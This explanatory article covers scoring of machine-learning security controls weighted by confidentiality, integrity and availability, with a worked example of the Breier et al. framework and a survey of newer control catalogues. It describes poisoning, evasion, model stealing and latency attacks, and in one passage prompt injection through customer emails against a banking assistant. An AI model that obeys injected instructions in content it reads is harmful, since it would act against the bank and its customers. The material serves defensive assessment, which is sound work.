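# Scoring an organisation's machine learning security: weighting controls by confidentiality, integrity and availability

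## What a security score for machine learning systems tries to measure

A security score for machine learning is a number, or a few numbers, summarising how well an organisation protects its models and the data and computers behind them. An assessor rates how thoroughly the organisation has put each control on a list in place, then weights the ratings and adds them up. A control is any measure that prevents, detects, limits or repairs a security failure, such as a password policy, a backup or a check on incoming data. Controls protect assets, which are anything of value that an attack could harm, such as a dataset, a model or a business task that depends on one. The overall state of this protection at a given time is the organisation's security posture, so the score is often called a "posture score".

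The approach comes from general information security. Machine learning complicates it, because a model can fail under attack in ways that a conventional program cannot.

### One model, from data to decision

A bank's card-fraud detector, for example, relies on a rule for what counts as fraud that nobody writes down in full. A training algorithm works it out from past transactions labelled fraudulent or genuine. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A transaction arrives with raw features such as the amount, the card brand and the merchant's country, and the system adds aggregated features computed from the history of the same card or payment terminal. Hand-written rules and a trained model then judge the transaction, which goes through only if both accept it. Human investigators see only the few most suspicious cases.

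That judgement depends on many components. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists them, using the platforms of Uber and Google as reference. Software pulls records from a large central store, checks them for anomalies, cleans them and turns them into features. People or programs attach labels. Training produces a model file, which is stored in a repository, tested on held-back data and often tried on a small share of live traffic. The model then goes into full use, while a monitor watches for falling performance. Because fraud patterns drift, the bank often repeats this process to retrain the model on fresh data.

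An attacker can target a machine learning system during training or once it is in use. During training, the attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. For the bank, that could mean a corrupt employee who labels cases, or a tampered software library. Retraining gives attackers more opportunities. In the real poisoning cases that the taxonomy describes, including a campaign against Gmail's spam filter, attackers relied on models that kept learning from new inputs. Once the detector is in use, anybody with a card can submit an input and see the result. But fraudsters have a limited number of cards, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, and may lose one when an attempt fails.

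### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort possible harms by three attributes. Confidentiality means keeping information from those who should not have it. Integrity means keeping it correct, and availability means keeping it usable.

Two attacks on confidentiality require only the ability to query the model. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. That can be a serious leak by itself, and Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. In model stealing, also called model extraction, the attacker sends chosen queries, records the answers and trains a near-copy on them. A fraud gang would probably find the copy more useful than personal information from the training data, because it could test thousands of transactions on the copy without having a card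 blocked.

Integrity can fail during training or later. Poisoning corrupts the training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the training labels cut a fraud detector's recall, the share of actual frauds it catches, from 88% to 47%. That is a lot of labels for an outsider to alter, and Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it takes some control over training.

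In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to the model, not the model itself. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, trained a simple classifier on public data about 284,807 card transactions from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They took the frauds that the classifier had caught and shifted every feature slightly to make the transaction look more legitimate. Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56, so the classifier missed about four in ten of the frauds it had previously caught.

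That figure probably overstates what a thief could do. The researchers had full access to the model's internals, and 28 of the 30 features they shifted were statistical blends of the original transaction details. A real fraudster can choose the amount, but cannot change the card's fixed features and usually does not know its history. Fraud is easier in one respect than the better-known attacks on image classifiers, because hardly anyone looks at an individual card payment, while an altered picture has to look normal to a person.

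The availability attack peculiar to machine learning is an input built to exhaust computing resources. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a system with traffic. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a single well-formed input of normal size can make some models do disproportionate internal work. It passes filters that count requests or measure their size, and it may leave the prediction unchanged, in which case monitoring accuracy alone won't detect it. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) cites early results in which energy use and delay rose roughly 30-fold on language models, and one input slowed a commercial translation service's response from about a millisecond to several seconds.

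This attack needs a model whose workload depends on the input, such as a language model that reads insurance claims. It has little effect on a classifier as simple as the one in *Foe for Fraud*, which does the same few multiplications for every transaction. Gu and colleagues argue that even when a model is vulnerable, the damage depends on the surrounding system: how much slack it has, whether a time limit cuts the work short, and what happens when an answer comes late. If the bank approves a payment whenever the detector fails to reply in time, an attacker can get a fraudulent payment approved by slowing the detector down enough.

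The three attributes do not divide attacks cleanly. Vassilev and colleagues classify plain data poisoning as an availability attack because it degrades the model for everybody, but they classify poisoning as an integrity attack when it targets chosen cases or plants a hidden trigger. Under their scheme, the insurance experiment might well count as an availability attack. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticise the NIST taxonomy for describing the same attack in several places. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types and link each type to the attributes it can damage. The choice of scheme affects scoring, because anyone using a method that gives every control separate weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability has to decide which attribute a poisoning defence serves.

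### Why ordinary control lists missed these attacks

Organisations already had long catalogues of controls, such as the international standard ISO 27001 and NIST's Special Publication 800-53. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, note that these general frameworks predate attacks on machine learning, and they trace the resulting gap in coverage to how people build models. Programmers write conventional software to a specification that testers can check it against, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so anyone who changes the data changes the behaviour without touching the code. Bitton and colleagues make the same point about risk-assessment tools, which treat a file of training data like any other file, although tampering with it can alter decisions far beyond the machine that stores it.

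Testing does not close the gap because testing a model exhaustively is hard to impossible, according to Breier and colleagues. Suppose the fraud detector has 30 features and each can take only ten values. There are then 10³⁰ possible transactions, and at a billion tests a second the bank would need about 30 trillion years to test them all.

Many ordinary controls keep unauthorised people out, but the fraudster who evades the detector is using the payment system in the permitted way. The bank can have its passwords, encryption and software updates in perfect order and still accept the disguised transaction. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, written at the research organisation MITRE, warn that assessors whose criteria come from traditional systems may miss such threats. To address this, they keep the NIST catalogue but ask how each threat affects four elements of a system: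 its operating environment, software platform, model and data.

### Four things a number might report

Suppose the bank's list now covers both kinds of threat, and the assessor gives the bank a score of 0.8. That score could mean at least four things.

1. **Controls present.** The bank has put in place 80% of what is on the list.
2. **Controls that work.** 80% of the list is in place and does its job, under test and in daily use.
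3. **The chance of a successful attack.** The bank has, say, an 80% chance of getting through the year without one.
4. **Expected loss.** The score stands for an amount of money: the chance of each kind of attack times what it would cost, added up over all kinds.

Counting controls, testing them and estimating expected loss can lead to very different assessments, as these invented figures show. Bank A has eight of ten listed controls, so it scores 0.8 for presence. Testers acting as attackers find that three of the eight do not stop them, which lowers the score to 0.5. If the chance of a successful attack is 10% a year and the attack would cost £3 million, the expected annual loss is £300,000. Bank B has the same controls and test results, so it also scores 0.8 and 0.5. But it handles ten times as much money and attracts more criminals, so its chance of a successful attack is 20% a year,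 the attack would cost £30 million and the expected annual loss is £6 million.

Each step down the list needs evidence that the step before did not. Someone has to check that a control works as well as that it is present. Breier and colleagues cite an older checklist that covers whether a control is present and functional, operates without errors and achieves the goal of the security policy, and whether staff follow the procedures. These checks are unusually hard for machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that stronger attacks soon broke, including 13 that one research team bypassed. A bank that had installed any of those 13 could truthfully have reported having a "defence against evasion", even though attackers could bypass it.

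The third and fourth meanings are about risk, which Vassilev and colleagues define as a measure of how far a potential event threatens an organisation and how severe the outcome would be. To estimate risk, the bank needs to know how often attackers try and how often they succeed. Recent figures are poor evidence of either. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the 602 organisations in its sample had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. But all of them had suffered a breach of some kind between March 2025 and February 2026, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate among organisations in general. Hale (2026), in *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues*, reports that four in five organisations experienced an AI security "incident or vulnerability". A vulnerability is a weakness, whether or not anyone has used it, so a count that includes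 vulnerabilities will be far higher than a count of breaches.

The evidence suggests that real attackers seldom use the methods described in research papers. The most common causes in IBM's data on AI breaches were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%), which ordinary control lists already cover. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 images that the detector had marked uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred the picture instead of computing optimal changes to it. A score that counted only defences specific to machine learning would therefore miss much of the danger, just as the older lists did by leaving those defences out.

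Most posture scores measure the first meaning, with some of the second mixed in. This is understandable, since an assessor can establish from interviews and documents whether a control exists, but nobody has good data on the chance of attack. The framework of Breier and colleagues has "risk management" in its title, and its final figure is supposed to indicate how well the organisation's assets are protected, yet its formulas contain no term for the probability of an attack. A director who sees 0.8 under such a heading will very likely mistake it for a measure of how much danger the organisation is in.

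### Who wants the number, and for what

Boards want a security score to help them set budgets. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports a survey by the consultancy PwC of 3,934 business and technology leaders. Half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among the five threats they felt least prepared for, and 84% of security and finance leaders expected cyber budgets to grow. Feeling unprepared is not the same as being attacked, but it does influence spending. To spend that money well, a board would need to know how much each extra control reduces expected loss. The survey instead counts the controls in place, and found that the average company has put three of seven data risk measures in place throughout the organisation.

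Evidence that a supplier's controls work would be more useful than a list of them to a business customer deciding whether to give the supplier its data. Regulators and government bodies can often make more use of knowing which controls are in place, because many rules require particular safeguards. US federal agencies generally follow a NIST procedure in which they select controls, implement and assess them, and then decide whether to authorise the system. Kressel and colleagues use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains with controls in place, which the organisation can accept, transfer or manage by other means, including insurance.

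An insurer that takes on this risk needs the fourth meaning to set a price. It might use IBM's average of $4.99 million per breach, which covers breaches of every kind, as a first guess at the cost. But it has no comparable figure for the chance that a given bank's fraud detector will be the next target, and a posture score does not provide one.

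## A complete calculation, step by step

A posture score of this kind is a weighted average, a method decision theorists call simple additive weighting. People also use it to compare job offers or computers on several attributes. A guide for UK civil servants, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), has an example with four criteria, weighted 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. An option that scores 100, 75, 75 and 100 on them gets 25 + 37.5 + 7.5 + 15 = 85.

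The method is sound only if the weights are meaningful, the ratings are numbers on comparable scales, and the value of doing well on one attribute does not depend on the others. MacCrimmon (1968) set out these conditions in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, and remarked that users seldom check them. The last condition is doubtful for security controls, since an alarm is of little use if nobody responds to it.

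MacCrimmon used the method to choose between three imaginary weapon systems, which scored 6.5, 4.6 and 6.7. The 6.7 matters only because it is higher than the 6.5. An organisation that scores only itself has no other scores to compare with, so people read its score as a level of security. Anything that raises or lowers all scores together would leave a ranking unchanged, but here it makes the organisation look more or less secure.

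Jakub Breier built weighted sums for ordinary security before he co-wrote the 2020 framework for machine learning. Breier, Hofbauer and Hudec (2011), in *Risk Analysis supported by Information Security Metrics*, scored the controls in the standard ISO 27002 from things an organisation can count. Their score for a security policy document gives 40% of the weight to the share of employees who know the document, 40% to the number of security briefings a year and 20% to the share of job descriptions that mention the policy. Three briefings are enough for full marks on the second measure, and 20% of job descriptions is enough on the third. A firm where half the staff know the document, with three briefings a year and the policy mentioned in 10% of job descriptions, would score 20 + 40 + 10 = 70%. *Towards a security evaluation model based on security metrics* (2012) linked the clauses of ISO 27002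 to security attributes and produced a final score for each attribute.

The 2020 framework by Breier and colleagues keeps the weighted sum and the separate result for each attribute, but replaces the counts with an assessor's ratings of 31 evaluation factors, the items on the scored list.

### The ten steps

The first step happens once, for everybody. The other nine make up a single assessment.

1. **Set the base weights.** Rate each factor from 0 to 5 for how much it contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Do this twice, once for its proactive contribution, before an incident, and once for its reactive contribution, after one. Backups are proactive, for example, and forensic investigation is reactive.
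2. **Tailor the list.** Remove factors that cannot apply, such as labelling quality when a model learns from unlabelled data, and write down the reason.
3. **Value the assets.** Give each asset or business task a number from 1 to 100, then divide by the total to get its share.
4. **Map factors to assets.** Rate from 0 to 5 how much each factor helps to protect each asset. This is the mapping strength.
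5. **Calculate relative weights** from the base weights and mapping strengths.
6. **Test the sensitivity.** Vary the implementation scores to find out which factors move the result most, because those need the most careful rating.
7. **Rate the implementation.** Give each factor a score from 0 to 1 for how well the organisation has put it in place.
8. **Multiply** each implementation score by the factor's relative weight.
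9. **Add up** the products separately for each attribute, and for proactive and reactive protection.
10. **Decide.** Judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether some controls cost more than they are worth, and where an improvement would be cheapest.

Only steps 5, 8 and 9 are arithmetic on numbers already available. The rest require somebody to judge a large number of values. The base weights for 31 factors come to 186 numbers, and an organisation with 20 assets also needs 620 mapping strengths, 20 asset values and 31 implementation scores.

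### The five equations

The formulas are easiest to follow for one attribute and one domain at a time, say proactive confidentiality. (The paper writes the attribute as T and the domain, proactive or reactive, as D, and attaches both to most of its symbols.) Let *i* be a factor and *j* an asset. The inputs are:

- BW(*i*), the base weight of factor *i*, from 0 to 5;
- M(*i*, *j*), the mapping strength of factor *i* for asset *j*, from 0 to 5;
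- S(*i*), the implementation score of factor *i*, from 0 to 1;
- V(*j*), the value of asset *j* as a share of the total value of all assets.

Equation 1 gives the relative weight of a factor for an asset. Multiply the factor's base weight by its mapping strength, then divide by the sum of these products over all the factors, which *k* counts through:

W(*i*, *j*) = BW(*i*) × M(*i*, *j*) ÷ Σₖ (BW(*k*) × M(*k*, *j*))

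If the sum is zero, no listed factor contributes to that attribute of the asset, and the relative weight is zero. Otherwise, the asset's relative weights add up to 1.

Equation 2 gives the protection score of an asset, the sum over all factors of relative weight times implementation score:

P(*j*) = Σᵢ (W(*i*, *j*) × S(*i*))

Equation 3 gives what the paper calls the final score, where *m* is the number of assets:

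FS = Σⱼ P(*j*) ÷ *m*

The paper's text describes this as a sum of protection scores, but the formula divides by *m*, so it is a plain mean. The formula does not use asset values.

Equation 4 brings them in. The security coverage of an asset is its protection score times its value:

Cov(*j*) = P(*j*) × V(*j*)

Equation 5 adds these up to give total coverage:

TC = Σⱼ Cov(*j*)

Breier and colleagues define V as the asset's value, but they put total coverage on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage fits that scale only if V is the share from step 3. With the raw values in their example, the maximum would be 165.

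### Three factors and four assets

The paper's example has three numbered factors, with suggestions for what each could be. Factor 1 might be a load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines so that none is overwhelmed. Factor 2 might be a data store with spare copies, strong authentication and a record of who did what. Factor 3 might be robust training, which prepares a model for manipulated inputs. The four assets are unnamed and have values of 45, 10, 35 and 75. Dividing each value by the total of 165 gives shares of 0.27, 0.06, 0.21 and 0.45.

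The table lists the base weights in the order confidentiality, integrity, availability, followed by the mapping strengths.

| Factor | Proactive base weights | Reactive base weights | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 | Asset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load balancer | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2. Data store | 2, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Robust training | 4, 4, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

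Robust training is the strongest factor for proactive confidentiality and integrity, but it protects only assets 1 and 3. The data store helps every asset a little.

Breier and colleagues calculate the relative weights and then plot results for varying implementation scores, but they don't work out the result for one completed assessment. For example, suppose the load balancer is fully in place, the data store is half finished and nobody has started on robust training. The implementation scores are then 1, 0.5 and 0.

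For the proactive confidentiality of asset 1, the load balancer's product is 0 × 1 = 0, the data store's is 2 × 2 = 4 and robust training's is 4 × 5 = 20. The products add up to 24, so the relative weights are 0, 4/24 = 0.17 and 20/24 = 0.83. The protection score is (0 × 1) + (0.17 × 0.5) + (0.83 × 0) = 0.08. The other five results for asset 1 are calculated in the same way.

| Asset 1 | Products for factors 1, 2, 3 | Sum | Relative weights | Protection score |
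|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive confidentiality | 0, 4, 20 | 24 | 0, 0.17, 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Proactive integrity | 0, 6, 20 | 26 | 0, 0.23, 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Proactive availability | 4, 2, 0 | 6 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.83 |
| Reactive confidentiality | 0, 8, 10 | 18 | 0, 0.44, 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Reactive integrity | 0, 6, 10 | 16 | 0, 0.375, 0.625 | 0.19 |
| Reactive availability | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

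Asset 1 is therefore well protected against going offline but badly protected against leaks and corruption. Its confidentiality and integrity scores are low because robust training, which accounts for most of the weight in both, has a score of 0.

### From one asset to six totals

Asset 1 has 27% of the total value, so it adds 0.27 × 0.08 = 0.02 to the organisation's total coverage for proactive confidentiality. The other three assets add 0.03, 0.04 and 0.23, for a total of 0.32. Repeating this for every attribute and domain gives the following results.

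| | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 | Asset 4 | Final score | Total coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of value | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.45 | | |
| Proactive confidentiality | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Proactive integrity | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Proactive availability | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Reactive confidentiality | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
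| Reactive integrity | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reactive availability | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

There are six results because every factor has six base weights, and the framework does not merge them at this stage. Keeping them separate is useful because the average coverage of 0.54 would hide that the organisation has nearly all the availability protection on the list but only about a third of the protection for confidentiality and integrity. A hospital worried about leaked records and a factory worried about downtime would want to read different rows. The paper's cost equations let an organisation add up whichever of the six it cares about.

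Separating proactive from reactive protection makes less difference in this example, though it could matter a lot elsewhere. The data store has a base weight of 2 for preventing loss of confidentiality and 4 for dealing with it afterwards, perhaps because its access records help investigators. An organisation that relied on controls like this would have a low proactive score and a higher reactive one. A single confidentiality score would not show that the organisation mostly finds out about leaks after they happen.

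The final score and total coverage are close in four of the six rows but differ clearly for availability, because asset 2 has no reactive availability protection. The final score is a plain mean over four assets, so this removes a quarter of the available marks. Asset 2 has only 6% of the value, so total coverage loses just 0.06. Total coverage seems the better summary if the asset values are right, but a director who saw a column headed "final score" could reasonably assume that it took everything into account.

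### What the division does to the score

Equation 1 divides by the total protection that the listed factors offer an asset. A protection score therefore measures the fraction of that protection that is in place, but not how strong the protection is.

Only the data store proactively protects asset 2's availability, with a base weight of 1 and a mapping strength of 2. Their product is 2, whereas two ratings of 5 would give 25. Because no other factor contributes, the data store still gets a relative weight of 1.00. If the organisation finished the data store, asset 2 would get a perfect score of 1.00 for proactive availability, even though the assessor had rated that control as barely relevant.

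The division also gives the organisation an incentive to shorten the list. Suppose it decides in step 2 that robust training does not apply to its models. The data store is then the only factor left for confidentiality and integrity, so every asset scores 0.50 on both. Total coverage for proactive confidentiality rises from 0.32 to 0.50, although the organisation's defences have not changed. Breier and colleagues require valid, documented reasons for removing a factor. The example suggests that reviewers should read those reasons before looking at the score.

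Dividing in a different way can give quite a different answer. Instead of dividing for each asset separately, an assessor could multiply every product by its asset's value, add them all up, and divide once at the end. For proactive confidentiality, the protection in place would come to 220 and the protection on offer to 1,480, a ratio of 0.15. The paper's method gives 0.32 from the same inputs. Tofallis warns in *Add or Multiply?* that in simple additive weighting, the seemingly innocuous choice of how to normalise the data can change the ranking markedly.

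The two scores measure different things. In the paper's method, asset 1 has 27% of the influence because it has 27% of the value. In the pooled version, it has 73% because robust training could benefit it so much. Both methods are defensible, and I would not call either score the true one. But a board with a target of 0.3 would meet it under one method and fall short by half under the other.

### Thresholds

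Averages let strong results make up for weak ones. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, published in 2024 by the UK's Government Analysis Function, calls such methods "compensatory", and suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion as a partial remedy. Breier and colleagues likewise allow an organisation to set a threshold for a single factor, an asset or a whole group of factors, such as those that concern data.

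In the example, a minimum of 0.25 for every protection score would flag seven of the 24 scores. Six of them concern the confidentiality or integrity of assets 1 and 3, where robust training has most of the weight. Half-finishing robust training would raise all six to 0.50. The seventh is the reactive availability of asset 2. Work on the three listed factors would not raise it, because none of them contributes to it, so the organisation would have to add a control to the list. Total coverage for reactive availability does not reveal this gap, since it is already 0.94, the highest figure these three factors can produce.

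A threshold has the opposite weakness to an average, because scores above the minimum earn no extra credit. In MacCrimmon's version, the decision-maker rejects any option that misses a minimum, which rules out the weapon system with the fastest delivery time. Small differences in rating can also decide the result when a score is close to the minimum. Asset 3 scores exactly 0.30 for reactive integrity, so it passes with a minimum of 0.30, but it would fail if the assessor had rated the data store at 0.49 instead of 0.5. The paper doesn't advise where to set the minimum, so an organisation has to decide what it would do about a failure before it can choose a sensible figure.

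### Errors in the printed tables

Equation 1 reproduces 69 of the 72 entries in the paper's table of relative weights to within rounding, and the other three are wrong. The 69 matches are good evidence for reading the formula as a product divided by a sum of products.

The paper prints 1.00 as the data store's weight for the reactive availability of asset 2, but the weight should be 0. The data store has a base weight of 0 for reactive availability, and the other two factors have no link to asset 2, so all the products are zero. The data store's weight is 1.00 in the other five columns for that asset, and someone may have repeated that value across the row.

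The remaining two are the weights for the reactive confidentiality of asset 3. The paper gives 0.57 for the data store and 0.43 for robust training. The products are 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 1 = 2, so the weights should be 0.67 and 0.33. The paper's weights would be correct if robust training had a base weight of 3, but the weights for asset 1 are consistent with the stated value of 2.

The asset values contain a smaller error. The paper gives the shares of assets 1 and 4 as 0.28 and 0.46, but 45/165 and 75/165 round to 0.27 and 0.45.

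With the implementation scores used here, the error for asset 3 lowers total coverage for reactive confidentiality only slightly, from 0.39 to 0.38. The error for asset 2 is more serious because it raises total coverage for reactive availability from 0.94 to 0.97 and the final score from 0.75 to 0.88. Worse, it raises a protection score from 0 to 0.50, so the asset would pass the threshold and the assessment would miss the one gap that the listed controls cannot fill. Breier and colleagues want their method to reveal which measures are missing completely, and this gap is the only such case in their example.

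Mistakes like these are easy to make and hard to spot in a finished score. The UK civil service example has one too. Its option C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next, with no explanation. A change of weights then puts C ahead of option A, by 83 to 82.5, but with the original 40, C would score 75 and stay behind. Anyone who uses a weighted score for a real decision should probably have a second person recalculate it from the raw ratings.

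### No test on a real organisation

The three factors, the four assets and all their numbers are invented. Breier and colleagues did not apply the framework to a real organisation, compare two assessors' results or check scores against incidents. A reader could not easily do so from the paper either, because it describes implementation levels for its 31 factors but gives base weights only for the three invented ones. Base weights are supposed to stay the same from one assessment to the next, but if two organisations each made up their own, their scores would not be comparable.

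Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, object that earlier methods based on confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on weights assigned by experts and do not tie the result to concrete evidence. In their method, an assessor inspects specified files, such as lists of software dependencies and vulnerability scans, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then convert these scores into a feasibility level from 0 to 3 for each attack technique. People still have to use judgement to choose the rules and decide which controls count against which technique, but two assessors with the same files have less room to disagree.

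Huang and colleagues tried this on five real open-source AI projects. When they set a chosen group of controls to the top score, a summary index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for one project, KServe, and from 324 to 266 for another. The worst single attack technique remained as feasible as before because the controls against it were outside the group. The improvement came mostly from changing the inputs, and the method does not predict how often attacks happen.

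In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) present a narrower method that uses the 2020 paper's categories for describing attacks but not its scoring. They attacked one model, an undefended classifier of German street signs, by poisoning half of its training data, which cut its accuracy from 0.94 to 0.06. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes on a desktop computer. They found no common scale for steps, time and computing resources, so they reported the three separately, alongside the damage.

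## Choosing which controls to count

The worked example used three factors to keep the arithmetic short. A real assessment under the 2020 framework starts with 31. Someone had to choose which controls to include in that list, and that choice can change the score as much as any rating.

### The 31 factors

Breier and colleagues sort the factors into four groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Data (7) | Quality of collected training data, labelling quality, data and information flow, data storage, data governance, data quality reviews, data leveraging |
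| Model (7) | Model governance, model storage, model robustness, change control, computational redundancy, deployment guarantees, runtime validation |
| Execution environment (7) | System patches and versioning, software integrity, supply chain security, backups, maintenance, network monitoring, deployment validation |
| Security controls (10) | Cybersecurity roles and responsibilities, accountability, awareness and training, identity management and access control, business continuity and disaster recovery, incident reporting, incident response, forensics, incident mitigation strategy, communication of recovery activities |

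In the data group, the quality of collected data is mostly about provenance, meaning whether the bank knows where its transaction records came from and can tell if someone has altered them. Labelling quality depends on who decided which transactions were fraudulent and whether anyone checked those decisions. "Data leveraging" means having rules about public and other outside data, which someone could have tampered with before the bank downloaded it.

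Model robustness is the control called robust training in the worked example. Change control means keeping older versions and a way to go back to them, which would help if the bank found out that someone had poisoned last month's retraining. With computational redundancy, the bank runs several different models on each transaction and accepts the majority answer, so an attacker has to fool most of them.

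Supply chain security, in the environment group, covers what the organisation gets from outside suppliers. Deployment validation means retesting a model where it will run. Among the security controls, access control determines who can do what, and forensics means finding out, after an incident, what happened.

All 17 factors in the last two groups except deployment validation could appear on a list for any computer system. That seems sensible, because the causes of AI breaches in the IBM figures were mostly ordinary ones, such as misconfigured cloud services.

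The paper's abstract mentions only three domains: data, models and security controls. In the appendices, the execution environment is a fourth. The formulas don't use the groups, so total coverage is the same with three or four, but the number matters to an organisation that sets a minimum for each group. Suppose the seven environment factors average 0.2 and the ten security controls average 0.8. Grouped together, they average 0.55 and pass a minimum of 0.5, although the environment factors alone fall far below it.

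### What the list leaves out

The paper itself raises some concerns that its factors don't cover. Breier and colleagues describe attacks that extract a model's parameters through physical access to a device, but no factor covers physical security. They suggest asking whether a model's outputs stay confidential, but the data flow factor covers only data on its way to the model. They also describe model stealing, but no factor includes a limit on queries, which is an obvious way to slow it down. One assessor could stretch access control or robustness to cover some of these, but another might not.

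Other gaps exist because the paper dates from December 2020, before most organisations used large language models. Suppose the bank now adds an assistant that can read customers' emails, look up their accounts and freeze their cards.

An attacker could write an email containing instructions that the model might follow as if they came from the bank. No factor mentions this attack, which is called prompt injection. The assistant is also an agent, a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out, so it needs its own identity and limits on what it may do. The 2020 factor for access control covers enrolling users and matching their access to their roles, but it does not mention software that acts on its own.

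The assistant probably also uses a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the system searches for material to give the model with each question. These documents are neither training data nor part of the model. If the store's permissions are wrong, one customer could receive another's records.

Finally, the bank is likely to rent the model from a provider, in which case it can't inspect the training data or rate the labelling. The factor for deployment guarantees gives the lowest rating to a model that runs in an unknown third-party environment, but the list has no factor for assessing the provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) covers all four subjects, but it is a guide to building a security programme, not a list of controls.

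"Model robustness" in the 2020 list may be broad enough to include prompt injection, but one rating would then have to cover both the fraud detector and the assistant, whose defences have little in common. A bank that earned full marks for its fraud detector in 2021 could easily keep them without anyone assessing the assistant.

### The catalogues of 2025 and 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also publishes a list about eight times as long as the 2020 one. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains. The list includes the Alliance's entire existing catalogue for cloud computing. The new domain for model security has only 13 controls, though other domains also contain controls specific to AI.

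One of these requires an organisation to validate, filter, modify or block hostile input. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), auditors check that these defences cover prompt attacks in several languages, in code and in media other than text. They also check that the provider regularly has people attack its model. The control for agents is far vaguer. Its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents", which leaves the auditor to examine what the model can do and what limits it has.

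The matrix separates five roles, from cloud provider to customer, and each organisation selects the controls that fit its role. The bank would not lose marks for failing to secure the training of a model it rents. Whether this is fair depends on what the provider can prove. Kressel and colleagues warn that most organisations will acquire large language models rather than train their own, because training costs so much, and will have little or no way to determine the risk of running them.

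NIST is preparing shorter lists for particular uses, which it calls control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as complete sets of controls produced by tailoring a standard baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative assistants, predictive models such as the fraud detector, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. Its title follows an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

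The work appears to be running late. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) set a target of June 2026 for public drafts of the overview and the volume on predictive models, but in late October the project's website still had only the outline. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027. For now, organisations have no official American list of controls for agents and will have to assemble their own.

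OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, has moved faster. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a new list of the ten main risks for language model applications, along with an Agent Control Standard. It has also published version 1.0 of its AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of testable requirements. The pre-release *Preface* restricts the standard to data, models, pipelines, agents and inference, and excludes general application security. It also excludes anything an assessor cannot check objectively by testing, inspection or audit. Some of the 2020 factors, such as security awareness throughout an organisation, might not meet that condition.

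Bregkou's comparison of the matrix with five other frameworks shows how much these choices differ. The table shows how many of the 247 controls each framework covers.

| Framework | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, from the German security agency BSI | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO 42001, on managing AI | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
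| NIST's AI risk framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

An organisation that did everything AIUC-1 requires and nothing else would score 1.00 on AIUC-1's own list. On the matrix, with equal weights and half marks for partial coverage, it would score 0.43. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of the 104 missing controls, such as those for physical security, to other standards. Excluding those 97 from the count would raise the matrix score to 0.71.

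Bregkou also counts only what the other frameworks lack relative to the Alliance's matrix, so the comparison cannot show what the matrix itself lacks.

### A break-in through the sales software

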